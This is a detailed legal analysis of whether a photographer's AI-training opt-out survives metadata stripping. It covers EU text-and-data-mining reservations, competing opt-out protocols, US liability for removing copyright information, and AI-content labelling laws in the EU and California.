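Szpunar did find that Google might infringe publishers' rights through the chatbot's answers. One factor is whether the chatbot obtained an article by bypassing an effective technical barrier, such as a paywall. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that the opinion assumes publishers can bargain with AI companies, though no competition authority has found that they can. His criticism applies even more strongly to the photographer, who has little bargaining power if an intermediary can delete her refusal before a developer sees it.

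### Whether a refusal survives its deletion

The photographer's best argument comes from the wording of Article 4. The exception applies only if the rightsholder has not reserved the use of the work, and one work can exist as many files. That condition does not expressly require every copy to repeat the reservation. The photographer reserved the use of the flood picture when she set the Data Mining field, and the newspaper's delivery network had no authority to withdraw that reservation for her.

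The developer can reply that a reservation must be machine-readable so that software can act on it. In Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*, Paul Keller of Open Future reads the Hamburg appeal ruling as requiring opt-outs that automated systems can detect and follow in practice. LAION had argued that software must be able to find, understand and correctly classify an opt-out. The newspaper's copy contains no opt-out for a scraper to find. If a refusal recorded only in the agency's archive were enough, no developer could tell which pictures the exception covered, although the EU created the exception to increase legal certainty.

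The wording favours the photographer, but the purpose of machine-readability favours the developer. The Commission has left the meaning and scope of reservations to the Court of Justice. Until the Court rules, a photographer who relies only on embedded metadata risks losing a case about a copy whose metadata was stripped.

Her position would improve if the developer had another reasonable way to find the refusal. If the newspaper's page showed the agency's name and the developer's software could look the picture up in a public registry, the developer could no longer say that the refusal was undetectable. The AI Act's reference to state-of-the-art technologies also supports her position, since a method that was impractical in 2021 may be a normal precaution by 2027.

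She may also have to prove that she objected before the developer made its copy. An XMP field is poor evidence because anyone can add it later without leaving a trace. A signed manifest with a trusted timestamp is better evidence, despite the weaknesses that Golaszewski and colleagues found. Keeping a signed copy in her own archive could therefore help her in court, even if every public copy has lost its manifest.

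The exception covers only lawfully accessible works. If the reader who shared the picture on a social platform did so without permission, the photographer can argue that the exception never applied to that copy. That argument doesn't help with the newspaper's copy, which the agency licensed.

### Where each opt-out disappears

TDMRep and the Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) assertion are less familiar than robots.txt and the IPTC field. TDMRep consists mainly of a flag that reserves rights over text and data mining and an optional link to a policy file, which can include terms such as a duty to pay. The CAWG assertion puts the refusal in a C2PA manifest.

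| Opt-out | Stored | When a website resizes the picture | When someone copies it to another site |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | On the site that hosts the picture | Unaffected | Left behind |
| TDMRep flag | On the website | Unaffected | Left behind |
| IPTC Data Mining | In the file's XMP data | Lost under most default settings | Kept if the file is unchanged |
| CAWG assertion | In the file's C2PA manifest | Lost unless the service preserves manifests | Kept if the file is unchanged |

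The first two protect the agency's own website, and the other two protect a file that passes intact from the agency to a client. A social platform defeats all four by hosting the picture at a new address and re-encoding it.

Embedded opt-outs complement robots.txt, but they add little if few copies keep them. Suppose developers find 1,000 copies of pictures whose owners have refused training. Of these, 300 are on the owners' own sites, which disallow scraping in robots.txt, and 700 are on other sites that allow it. Developers who obey robots.txt leave out the 300. If the IPTC opt-out field survives on one in ten of the other copies, developers who also read it leave out another 70, for a total of 370. If it survives on six in ten, they leave out another 420, for a total of 720.

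### The consultation on seven protocols

The Commission began choosing additional protocols for the code in December 2025. Its questionnaire covered seven that the EU's intellectual property office had identified in a study. Open Future and the German digital industry association, in Bitkom's *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), described their condition in January 2026:

| Protocol | How it works | Condition in January 2026 |
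|---|---|---|
| TDMRep | Flag and policy file on a website | Limited use, mainly by news publishers close to its development |
| C2PA training assertion | Refusal in a signed manifest | Mature specification, few users |
| AI.txt | Text file on a website | Apparently not maintained |
| Do Not Train registry | Central list run by Spawning | Apparently not maintained, no longer public |
| JPEG Trust | Refusal in a picture's metadata | Still in development |
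| TDM·AI | Registry based on ISCC fingerprints | Not yet in use |
| Open Rights Data Exchange | Rights records on a blockchain | Early and untested |

That leaves two protocols that owners could readily use, TDMRep and the C2PA-based assertion. The IPTC Data Mining property was not one of the seven, though picture-desk software already included it. In its response, IPTC mentioned the property and its own part in developing TDMRep and C2PA. CEPIC later asked the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata alongside the shortlisted protocols.

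The Commission planned two workshops, the first to discuss its draft assessment and the second to reach agreement. It would then publish a list and review it at least every two years, according to SCL's *European Commission consults on protocols for reserving rights*. The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026, and CEPIC's *European Commission Publishes Summary Report Following TDM Opt-Out Protocol Workshop* (2026) announced the summary report that followed. CEPIC's *AI Opt-Out protocols Where Are We?* describes strong disagreement in the consultation.

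The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, says in the Disruptive Competition Project's *Copyright & AI* that participants also disagreed at the workshop and that the Commission delayed the second workshop as a result. The Commission appears not to have published a list by early December 2026.

CCIA complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations from the workshops, which left AI developers underrepresented. The Commission's list of eligible participants included rightsholder associations but no equivalent category for technology companies. However, the Commission also invited every AI company that had signed the code by default, so those developers could take part directly.

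CCIA and Bitkom also object that TDMRep is not a formal web standard. A community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) developed it through a less formal process than the one for W3C standards. CCIA would prefer the Commission to wait for the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains robots.txt. The IETF's AI Preferences group is writing a common vocabulary for stating which uses of a work an owner allows, and a way to express it in robots.txt.

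A shared vocabulary would resolve the ambiguity that arises when a site's opt-out signals conflict. CCIA gives the example of a site that refuses all mining through its TDMRep flag but allows OpenAI's GPTBot in its robots.txt. A developer can't tell whether the site made an exception for OpenAI or forgot to update a file. The two protocols can't express the same choices, since TDMRep's flag applies to every bot and every purpose. A publisher that wants to appear in search results but refuse training needs a more precise signal.

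Progress has been slow, however. Keller, who co-edits the vocabulary, reported in December 2025 that the draft had only two terms, "Foundation Model Production" and "Search", and that neither was close to consensus. Other groups had by then published their own vocabularies. One is Really Simple Licensing, a protocol from a group supported mainly by US publishers and delivery networks. It uses robots.txt and HTTP headers to point crawlers to a licence file, distinguishes AI training from AI answers and search, and can state payment terms.

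If the Commission waits for the IETF, robots.txt will be the only listed way for owners to opt out until then. Even a finished IETF vocabulary wouldn't protect copies on other sites if owners could use it only in robots.txt.

### Is routine stripping a reason to reject embedded opt-outs?

CCIA argues that platforms routinely strip embedded metadata when they compress files, and that preserving it would require "a disruptive overhaul of web architecture". Bitkom makes the same point about C2PA and warns of "metadata decay", in which copies of one work carry conflicting claims. Open Future, which supports opt-outs, agrees that C2PA is not enough on its own because metadata gets stripped, but considers it useful for files that pass through managed channels.

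As the web currently works, a photographer who relied on the IPTC field alone would leave most of her public copies unprotected.

CCIA and Bitkom go further and treat stripping as a reason not to make developers honour embedded opt-outs at all. This doesn't follow, because a developer who finds a copy of the flood picture with its Data Mining field intact can read the refusal, whatever happened to other copies. Free tools can already read the field, and the check takes place before the developer's software re-encodes the picture. When other companies strip metadata, the check finds fewer opt-outs but is no harder to run.

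The argument also lets intermediaries defeat the signal by deleting it. If platforms and delivery networks strip opt-outs, photographers have little reason to add them, and few files contain them. Measure 1.3 then excludes the protocol because owners have not widely adopted it, so intermediaries have no new reason to preserve it. Bitkom says its members include platform operators and almost all the global players in the digital economy. Some of them may therefore be doing the stripping that Bitkom cites.

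CCIA also overstates the burden of change. Imgix, for example, already preserves IPTC and XMP data when a customer changes one setting. Preserving signed manifests is harder, so CCIA's objection is stronger against the CAWG assertion than against the IPTC field.

A robots.txt opt-out does not follow a picture to another site. If being lost in transit disqualifies metadata opt-outs, it would disqualify robots.txt too. CCIA nevertheless considers robots.txt the only opt-out mature enough to rely on. A fair comparison would count how many copies of a picture each protocol protects, and nobody seems to have measured that.

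A more serious objection is that a refusal in a file doesn't prove ownership. Anyone can add one, even to thousands of public-domain photographs, and a C2PA signature may identify a camera or program without showing who owns the copyright. But robots.txt doesn't verify ownership either, since a site's administrator may not own any of the pictures on it.

Developers could honour an unverified refusal but require better evidence before relying on a field marked "allowed". If a refusal is false, they lose one picture, which they can usually replace, but a false permission could lead them to use a picture against its real owner's wishes. If two copies of the flood picture carry different values, following the stricter one avoids most of the harm from old metadata. A photographer who later sells a training licence can tell the buyer to ignore the old field.

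CCIA and Bitkom also warn that signed opt-outs could attach personal identities to pictures. CCIA says C2PA deliberately left identity features out of its specification after human rights groups warned of danger to journalists and dissidents. This risk is a good reason not to make an identity compulsory, but it isn't a reason to reject embedded opt-outs generally, because the IPTC field can carry a refusal without a name.

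CEPIC overstates the case for IPTC metadata when it calls it an "established and effective" opt-out mechanism. It says the format has carried rights information for more than 20 years, which is true of credits and copyright notices, but the Data Mining field dates only from 2023 and is still rare in news images. CEPIC is more convincing when it calls the field complementary to robots.txt and TDMRep, because the three fail at different points.

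### The uptake figures

Uptake matters because Measure 1.3 requires protocols that aren't formal standards to be widely adopted. Bitkom puts use of TDMRep at less than 3% and calls adoption of C2PA opt-outs "statistically non-existent", with fewer than 50 signed images. It gives no source for either number, though it says its answers draw on feedback from members.

The 3% has no stated denominator, so it could be a share of websites, publishers or Bitkom's own members. In a 2025 presentation at the W3C, the community group behind TDMRep pointed to adoption by major newspapers, academic publishers and ebook distributors, but its summary gives no percentage. Open Future's description of limited use among publishers connected to the project fits both accounts, because a few large publishers can adopt a protocol even if few others do.

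Bitkom's figure of fewer than 50 signed images can't be the worldwide total of C2PA images, since several AI companies add manifests to their output. Bitkom may have meant images whose manifest contains a training refusal, or images in a particular sample. IPTC's count of about 40 news photographs can't be the source, because it came ten months after Bitkom's paper and covered all manifests. The Commission should give Bitkom's figure little weight unless it learns what was counted. The claim that few people use C2PA opt-outs is probably correct, because Open Future, which is more sympathetic to opt-outs, also saw limited adoption.

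### A registry based on fingerprints

If the photographer registered the flood picture's fingerprint together with her refusal, a developer could find the refusal even from a copy that had lost all its metadata, so the newspaper and the social platform wouldn't have to preserve that metadata.

In 2026 the European Commission told Parliament that it was finishing a study on whether such a registry is desirable and technically feasible. Creative Commons' *Key Issues* (2026) proposes a standard for opt-outs and an EU registry, because developers don't consistently respect existing tools and find it hard to determine a work's copyright status. Governments may be harder to persuade, since their views on an EU-wide database diverged significantly in the Council's survey.

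The Commission describes the registry as a complement to other opt-outs and says it must respect the Berne Convention, the main international copyright treaty. The treaty bars countries from making copyright protection depend on formalities such as registration. Recognizing only opt-outs in the registry would come close to doing that, so a photographer who never registered would still need another valid way to opt out.

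Bitkom objects that ISCC fingerprints are outdated and prone to false matches, that searching at web scale takes a lot of computing power, and that anyone could register someone else's work. False matches do little harm if a developer only discards the matching pictures. Missed matches are a bigger problem for the photographer, and even the best fingerprints that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested missed about a quarter of altered copies. A registry would recover many opt-outs lost with the metadata, but the lack of a match wouldn't prove that the photographer had consented to training.

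False registrations need a remedy, particularly if a registry entry could lead to payment. The registry's operator could accept refusals on a simple declaration, let others dispute them, and ask for proof of ownership only when someone does. This would take less work than checking millions of entries in advance, but some public-domain works would be wrongly excluded until someone noticed.

An opt-out registry can also become unavailable. Open Future says that Spawning's Do Not Train registry received several million entries in its early phase, but by January 2026 it was no longer publicly accessible. Owners who had relied on it had to start again elsewhere. A public registry would need long-term funding and a way to export its entries, and developers would need a legal reason to consult it.

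The Commission could supply that reason by adding the registry to its list of recognised protocols. A signatory would then have to check the newspaper's copy of the flood picture against the registry even though the file contained no refusal. In practice, this would settle much of the uncertainty about stripped copies, whatever the courts decide about Article 4. A developer could also repeat the check before each round of training to find refusals that owners had registered since the last one.

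### The UK's shelved plan and the EU's review

The UK considered a similar opt-out and then set it aside. Its government had consulted on four options: leaving copyright law as it was, requiring a licence in all cases, creating a broad mining exception, or creating an exception with opt-outs and transparency measures. It originally preferred the last. The government's *Report on Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* notes that the technology sector's views made up a significant but smaller number of the responses.

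Shelving the plan keeps the burden on developers. The UK's existing text and data mining exception covers only non-commercial research, so a company that copies the flood picture in the UK to train a commercial model generally needs permission or another exception. Deleting the Data Mining field doesn't change that, because the photographer never had to object. UK law therefore protects owners from metadata stripping better than the EU's rule does.

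Metadata still matters under the UK approach. A developer who wants to buy a licence has to find the photographer, which is difficult if her name is missing from the file. The photographer also has to discover the copying and prove where it happened, since a company may train its model in a country with looser rules. Individual licences may be impractical for a developer who wants to use billions of pictures lawfully, which is one reason governments considered an opt-out.

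In March 2026, the European Parliament declared the EU's existing copyright framework insufficient for generative AI, and the Commission is reviewing the 2019 directive. The Commission consulted on AI and copyright from 29 September to 3 November, and the results might lead to reform, according to Europeana Foundation's *Copyright office hours* (2026). A revised Article 4 could specify whether a reservation covers every copy of a work or only copies where software can detect the reservation.

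## Copyright liability for removing rights information

Opt-out rules apply to the AI developer who copies the flood picture, but whoever removed the photographer's name and terms from it is subject to older copyright laws. These are Section 1202 of the US Copyright Act, which dates from 1998, and Article 7 of the EU's Copyright Directive, from 2001. Both implement a provision of the WIPO Copyright Treaty of 1996.

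The EU directive calls the protected material rights-management information, and US law calls it copyright management information. Both definitions cover the terms of use and details that identify a work, its author or its owner. The flood picture's creator field, copyright notice and licence link all qualify. The Data Mining field probably does too, because a training prohibition is a term of use.

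A Digital Source Type value does not identify an owner or set terms of use, so a platform that deletes the AI mark from the robot picture probably breaks neither law. It may break newer laws, such as California's ban on knowingly removing provenance data.

### What a claimant has to prove

An early draft of the treaty would have banned any knowing removal of rights information without authority. Delegates asked for a link to infringement, and the final text requires one, as Judge Berzon (2018), in *Stevens v. CoreLogic*, explains. Section 1202 has the same requirement, so a claimant has to prove two kinds of knowledge:

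| | Removing the information | Distributing copies without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Neither the owner nor the law allowed the removal | The same |
| Knowledge of the removal | The defendant removed or altered the information intentionally | The defendant knew that someone had removed or altered it without authority |
| Knowledge of the effect | The defendant knew, or had reasonable grounds to know, that the removal would induce, enable, facilitate or conceal infringement | The same, for the distribution |

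A newspaper would escape liability for distributing the flood picture if it didn't know that its delivery network strips metadata. The network knows that its software does this, but it may have no reason to expect copyright infringement as a result.

Article 7 similarly requires EU countries to provide protection against anyone who knowingly and without authority removes electronic rights information or distributes works from which it has been removed. This applies only if the person knows, or has reasonable grounds to know, that doing so assists or conceals an infringement. National law determines the remedies.

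In the US, a claimant can choose statutory damages of $2,500 to $25,000 per violation instead of proving a financial loss, as Truskowski (2022) explains. If a court counted the removal of rights information from 100 pictures as 100 violations, the claimant could receive $250,000 to $2.5 million. Bersh (2026) calls such damages disproportionate and argues that section 1202 is broader than ordinary copyright law, because it has no fair use defence and doesn't require claimants to show that copyright protects the work.

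### Stevens v. CoreLogic

Robert Stevens and Steven Vandel photographed houses for sale and licensed the pictures to estate agents. The agents uploaded them to property databases that ran on CoreLogic's software, which made a smaller copy of each picture and deleted the original. The software used image libraries that could not read or write EXIF data, so the copies had none.

The photographers sued in May 2014. Within a few months CoreLogic had changed its software to copy EXIF data into the resized pictures, though the photographers said it still removed IPTC data. CoreLogic also used their pictures in products for mortgage lenders, so the photographers accused it of both removing the information and distributing the stripped copies.

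In *Stevens v. CoreLogic, Inc.*, the trial court ruled for CoreLogic without a trial, and the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, upheld that decision in June 2018. The photographers had argued that removing metadata deprives an owner of one way to identify an infringing copy. The court replied that this is true of any metadata removal, so accepting the argument would leave the knowledge requirement with no effect. A claimant needs evidence that future infringement is "likely, albeit not certain", such as a past pattern of infringement that the defendant knew about. The court later amended its opinion to add that it is also enough if the defendant had reasonable grounds to be aware of the removal's probable effect.

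The photographers had no such evidence, and neither could name an infringement that the missing metadata had assisted. Vandel had learned of two unauthorised uses of his pictures, both times because an estate agent noticed. He had never looked at the metadata of a picture in a property database. Stevens hadn't realised he could read metadata from a picture on the internet.

CoreLogic's win did not depend on its stripping being automatic. The court expressly left open whether the removal was intentional, whether the photographers had implicitly permitted it, and whether a software company is liable for what its customers do with its product. A photographer who regularly used metadata to find infringers would have a better case, even if the other facts were the same.

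The court also reasoned that anyone who wants to use a picture undetected can delete the metadata themselves. This argument is persuasive about deliberate infringers but less so about careless ones. A small business that would have asked permission if it had seen a copyright notice may assume the flood picture is free to use when the name and notice are missing.

### The AI cases and the right to sue

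Raw Story and AlterNet, two US news publishers, sued OpenAI in February 2024. They alleged that it had removed authors' names, titles and other copyright information from thousands of articles before training ChatGPT on them. To have standing in a US federal court, a claimant must show a concrete injury. Judge Colleen McMahon dismissed the case in November 2024 because nobody outside OpenAI had seen the stripped articles. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Copyright Suit By 2 News Websites, For Now*, she was not convinced that removing the information without disseminating the articles resembled any harm that courts had traditionally recognised.

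Later that month, Judge Jed Rakoff of the same court allowed a similar claim by The Intercept, another news publisher, to go ahead (Nieman Lab, *Core copyright violation claim moves ahead in The Intercept's lawsuit against OpenAI*, 2024). He later explained that removing rights information interferes with a property right much as ordinary copyright infringement does. Raw Story and AlterNet (2025) told the trial court that, by April 2025, they were the only plaintiffs in the combined OpenAI cases whose removal claims had failed for lack of standing.

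On 4 December 2026, the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, revived the publishers' case. According to Raw Story (2026), it found that they had plausibly alleged an injury because OpenAI removed the information through text extraction, which involved making unauthorised copies of the articles. The publishers can now amend their complaint, but the court has not decided whether OpenAI broke the law.

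*US Appeals Court Revives Raw Story's Copyright Case Against OpenAI* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the court voted 2–1. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, arguing that the publishers would have suffered the same harm if OpenAI had left the rights information attached. The majority declined to decide whether removing the information is an injury in itself.

That open question matters more for platforms than for AI developers. When the agency uploads the flood picture, it normally permits the platform to copy it, so the photographer may not be able to base standing on unauthorised copying. But a platform shows the stripped picture to the public, so Judge McMahon's objection about dissemination wouldn't apply.

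### When a copy counts as stripped

In *Doe v. GitHub*, programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI over Copilot, an AI coding assistant trained on published code, including their own. Their licences required anyone who copied the code to include the author's name and copyright notice. The programmers alleged that Copilot sometimes reproduced their code almost word for word without either.

In 2024 Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the programmers' section 1202 claims because they had not plausibly alleged that Copilot produced identical copies (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub*, 2024). The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. It found that the programmers had standing because they faced a substantial risk of injury, but Judge Miller wrote in *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026) that Copilot creates new works that never contained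 the rights information, rather than removing it from an existing copy.

The court did not rule on whether the companies had removed information while preparing the training data. The programmers had not given enough notice that they wanted to pursue that theory, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Backs OpenAI, Microsoft Win Over Source Code Suit*. Their breach-of-contract claims were not part of the appeal.

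In *Doe v. Github* (2026), CCIA welcomes the ruling, in which the court agreed with the trade association's brief supporting the companies. But CCIA acknowledges that close resemblance between two works can still be circumstantial evidence that someone removed rights information. Bersh had proposed a stricter rule in March 2026, under which AI developers would be liable only for output that exactly matches their training data.

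A platform would have a weak argument if it extended the court's reasoning to re-encoding. It could say that the smaller version of the flood picture is a new file that never contained the photographer's name, so nobody removed anything. But the new file is still a copy of her existing work, whereas the court held that Copilot creates new works. The platform also had her name in the uploaded file when it made the copy. Still, *Stevens* didn't settle the point, because the court decided that case on knowledge alone.

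Section 1202 fits an image downloader such as img2dataset more easily than it fits Copilot's output, because the downloader starts with a particular photograph and writes a smaller copy of it. A claimant still has to describe the removal in enough detail. Law360's *Meta Staves Off 3D Artist's AI Training Suit, For Now* reported that in August 2026 a California judge dismissed a 3D artist's claim that Meta had removed copyright information from art used for AI training, but allowed the artist to try again.

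### Knowledge and fair use in AI training

AI developers usually choose the software that extracts text or re-encodes pictures, so they will find it hard to deny knowing that it discards copyright notices. Whether they knew this would assist infringement is more contested. Bersh argues that courts have applied the intent requirement so weakly that it barely limits AI claims. The Ninth Circuit applied it much more strictly in *Stevens*, but in that case both sides had already gathered evidence. Most of the AI rulings came at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiff's factual allegations are true.

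Fair use, the US doctrine that permits some copying without a licence, may also defeat these claims indirectly. Section 1202 has no fair use defence of its own, but if training is the only alleged infringement and a court finds that it was fair use, the developer had no infringement to conceal. A California judge rejected authors' removal claim against Meta on this ground in June 2025.

The combined OpenAI cases have not settled the issue. Sag (2026) argued in *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag*, dated 29 October, that the companies' training was highly transformative, which would favour fair use. Winning on standing may therefore not help Raw Story much if OpenAI later wins on fair use.

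| Case | Main issue | Latest reported ruling |
|---|---|---|
| *Stevens v. CoreLogic* | Knowledge that removal will assist infringement | CoreLogic won in 2018 |
| *Raw Story v. OpenAI* | Standing | Appeal court revived the claim in December 2026 |
| *The Intercept v. OpenAI* | Standing | Trial court let the removal claim proceed in November 2024 |
| *Doe v. GitHub* | Whether AI output removes information from a copy | Appeal court rejected the claim in September 2026 |

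### Whether intermediaries can still say they did not know

The opinion in *Stevens* cites published tests from 2015 in which seven of 15 social media sites, including Facebook, Instagram and Twitter, failed to preserve EXIF data. It also notes that ImageMagick copies that data when it resizes a picture. CoreLogic won anyway, because evidence that software loses metadata doesn't show that infringement will follow.

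The tests are more useful for proving that a platform knew about the removal. In 2016 a platform could plausibly say its engineers had never thought about IPTC fields, but that is much harder now that IPTC has published repeated tests and reports on news sites every month. Cloudflare and Fastly describe the removal in their documentation, so they can't credibly deny knowing about it. A company on C2PA's steering committee would also struggle to say it had never considered the loss of embedded information, though membership doesn't prove that it knew about a particular photographer's copyright notice.

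Existing standards and products also weaken the claim that platforms cannot preserve rights information. Imgix, for example, can keep IPTC and XMP data when it converts a file to another format. US law gives broadcasters and cable systems limited protection when keeping the information is technically impossible or too expensive, according to PolicyRisk's *Title 17, §1202*. Websites have no equivalent exception. However, a platform that could easily have kept the photographer's name may still have had no reason to expect an infringement, so feasibility alone does not establish knowledge.

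To prove the second kind of knowledge, the photographer needs records of what happened to her pictures. Suppose she finds 40 unlicensed copies of her work and traces 25 of them to one platform. Ten of the people who used those copies say they looked for an owner's name and found none. If she had sent the platform earlier examples and it kept removing her name, she could argue that it had reasonable grounds to expect more infringements. None of the published tests of metadata loss collected records like these.

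Her case is harder if the only infringement she can point to is AI training. The platform can reply that most downloaders don't read the Data Mining field, so deleting it changed nothing. In the EU, the developer's copying may even be lawful if a refusal no longer counts once someone has deleted it. The platform would then have assisted no infringement, and the photographer could lose against both companies even though her refusal was in the file when she uploaded it.

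Published tests can also help the intermediary. If a platform is widely known to strip metadata, it can argue that a photographer who uploads her pictures there has accepted the removal. This argument is plausible when the agency posts from its own account, particularly if the platform's terms mention the stripping, but not when a reader posts the flood picture without permission, because the reader can't give away the photographer's rights.

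The intermediary's best reply is that it treats every file alike, for speed, security and privacy, and knows of no particular infringement that will result. Under *Stevens*, this should defeat most claims based only on routine stripping. Privacy is a good reason to delete the GPS position but a poor one to delete a copyright notice that a professional added on purpose. Deleting the notice for a poor reason still doesn't prove that the intermediary knew someone would infringe. The reply becomes much weaker after a photographer has sent the intermediary specific evidence of infringements, because it can no longer say it knew only that infringement was possible in general.

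## What lost metadata means for AI labelling laws

Copyright law does little to protect the AI mark on the robot picture, but labelling laws cover such marks directly. The EU, California, China and India all require companies that offer AI generators to mark their output. Their rules differ on what a platform must do when it receives a marked file.

| Law | What the generator must do | What the platform must do | Platform duty since |
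|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Add a machine-readable mark | Nothing, unless it also generates or deploys AI content | None |
| California AI Transparency Act | Add a hidden disclosure | Detect and show provenance data, and not knowingly strip it | 1 January 2027 |
| China's labelling measures | Add a visible label and a metadata mark | Check metadata, label the post, write its own mark | 1 September 2025 |
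| India's 2026 IT rules | Add a visible label and permanent metadata | Ask the uploader, verify the answer, label the post | 20 February 2026 |

### Article 50 of the EU's AI Act

Article 50 places duties on providers and deployers of AI systems. Article 50(2) requires providers of generative AI systems to mark their output in a machine-readable way and make it detectable as AI-generated. Article 50(4) requires deployers to disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest. A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system, except for personal, non-professional purposes (IPTC, 2026). A platform that only carries other people's videos is neither a provider nor a deployer, so Article 50 doesn't require it to read a mark, keep it or show a label.

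The article has applied since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment to the Act, extended the deadline for the marking duty to 2 December 2026 for systems already on the market, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026). The firm puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. Quinn's robot picture dates from November 2025, so the duty did not yet apply to it.

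### The EU code on AI-generated content

*Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) describes how a company can comply. Signing is voluntary. The European Commission has accepted the code as adequate, so signatories can rely on it, while other companies have to justify their own methods to national authorities. The code uses "will" for measures that a signatory must take to comply and "encouraged" for optional ones.

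Signatories to the code will normally mark images, audio and video with both digitally signed metadata and an invisible watermark because, according to the code, no single technique is currently effective, reliable, robust and interoperable enough. A watermark alone is enough for plain text, which can't carry metadata, and for output that can't leave a closed product. Fingerprints are optional.

The code doesn't name C2PA, but IPTC considers it the only technology that meets the code's requirements for signed metadata. An unsigned Digital Source Type value is therefore no longer enough for signatories. In March 2026, Meta's generator seemed to write only that value, but Meta has since signed the code. If Meta adds C2PA manifests to its generated images, LinkedIn may be able to label them.

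The code also covers marks that already exist. If someone opens the robot picture in an AI editor and replaces the garden table, a signatory that runs the editor must try to keep the existing metadata mark in the new file, unless good-faith processing needs to change it. Signatories must also prohibit deliberate removal in their terms of use, and may not sell or advertise tools for defeating the marks.

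Signatories that run platforms or search engines are only "encouraged" to preserve marks on those services. Meta therefore has to mark an image that Meta AI generates, but Instagram may delete the mark when someone posts the image. The duty to keep existing marks could apply, however, if a platform runs uploads through its own AI system, for instance to sharpen old videos.

According to the European Commission (2026), 103 organisations had signed the section for AI providers by 18 November 2026, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. TikTok, X and Pinterest were not on the list, so even the encouragement did not apply to them.

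The code is more useful to people who want to check a suspicious file. Signatories must let the public detect their marks for free, though smaller signatories may charge for heavy use. By 2 February 2027, signatories must also make it possible to find the right detector without trying every company's. A fact-checker could then identify a video from its watermark after a platform had deleted the manifest. Ordinary viewers would still see no label unless the platform ran the detector, which it has no duty to do.

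### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, comes closer to imposing a duty on platforms. It requires services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those to elections and public debate. Article 35 lists measures they might take, such as marking deepfakes prominently and giving users an easy way to flag them.

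The list does not include preserving metadata, and a platform can choose other measures if they suit its risks. It could rely on uploaders' declarations and detection models while deleting every manifest it receives. To find a breach, the Commission would have to show that the platform's overall response to a risk was inadequate, which would be hard with only one unlabelled video. A pattern like the one in Indicator's audits would be better evidence, particularly before an election.

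### California's four statutes

In the California Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026), the chairs of the group that wrote the code's rules for AI providers called those rules "aligned" with California's. The two regimes treat generators similarly, but California has also written rules for platforms.

SB 942, the 2024 bill that created the AI Transparency Act, required providers of large AI generators to offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio. These duties began in August 2026 and at first covered only systems with more than one million monthly users, as TechInformed reported. SB 1000 removed that threshold on 30 September 2026 and took effect immediately. The text of SB 1000, reproduced by CalMatters (2026), also drops the requirement to offer users a visible label.

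The hidden disclosure must include a unique identifier and identify the provider, the system and its version, the time, and whether the system created or altered the content. As far as technically feasible, it must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove" and must work with recognised industry standards. An ordinary manifest meets the standards requirement but is easy to remove, while a proprietary watermark is harder to remove but doesn't meet the standards requirement. A watermark that leads to a stored C2PA manifest could meet both requirements, so California's rule may lead companies to use the same two layers as the EU code.

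In 2025, AB 853 added duties for three other groups. From 1 January 2027, sites that offer AI models for download may not knowingly supply one that omits the disclosure. Makers of cameras and phones must include provenance data by default in new devices from 2028. Large online platforms must detect and display provenance data from 1 January 2027, and may not knowingly strip it.

AGORA's *California AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act)* (2025) defines a large online platform as a social media, file-sharing or mass messaging service, or a standalone search engine, with more than two million monthly users. The definition doesn't include newspaper websites or content delivery networks, so Fastly could keep removing AI marks from a newspaper's pictures after January without breaching this part of the law.

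AB 2713, which the governor signed on the same day as SB 1000, rewrote the platform rules before they took effect. According to CalMatters, both chambers passed it with no votes against, and the film and recording industries supported it. The final text, in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026), extends the stripping ban to files that users download. It also covers provenance data "otherwise associated with" a file, which could include a manifest in an online repository that a watermark links to.

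### What counts as system provenance data

California's stripping ban protects digital signatures and "system provenance data", which is provenance data that can't reasonably be associated with a particular user and that concerns either content authenticity or the type of device, system or service that made the content. A statement that Bing Image Creator generated the robot picture fits this definition. The flood picture's caption, copyright notice and training prohibition don't, so a platform could comply by preserving every AI mark and still delete the photographer's opt-out.

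The data must also follow, or work with, a widely adopted specification from an established standards body. C2PA manifests should qualify. The plain IPTC field probably does too, because it comes from a standards body and several large companies use it.

SB 1000 may have introduced a gap. It defines provenance data as information about a file's origin "and the history of modifications", where the 2025 version had "or" instead of "and". A platform could use the new wording to argue that a Digital Source Type value on its own is unprotected because it records only the origin. That reading seems contrary to the law's purpose, since it would exclude one of the most widely used AI marks.

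The unique identifier creates another difficulty because the AI company may be able to connect it to a customer's account, while a stranger who sees it on a platform cannot. If "reasonably capable" refers only to what the platform or its users could find out, the identifier remains protected. If the phrase also covers what the AI company knows, a platform could treat many generators' marks as personal data.

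AB 2713 has an exception, meant to avoid a conflict with privacy, under which platforms need not maintain, display or offer personal information. But the exception applies to the duties on detection and display, and the stripping ban is in a separate subdivision. The ban covers any standard-compliant signature, and the law defines a signature as identifying "the user or entity" that vouches for the information. Read literally, the ban might require a platform to keep a signature that names a photographer. This should be uncommon, but it could happen where someone has added an identity assertion.

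### "Knowingly" and "technically feasible"

Under California's law, a platform that knows its software drops metadata has a weak defence if it claims not to have known that a particular video had any. Another part of the same section requires the platform to detect provenance data in the content it distributes. Once its software has found OpenAI's manifest in a video, the platform can hardly claim ignorance when it sends out copies without the manifest. A prosecutor also does not have to prove that the platform expected copyright infringement, which was the photographers' main difficulty in *Stevens*.

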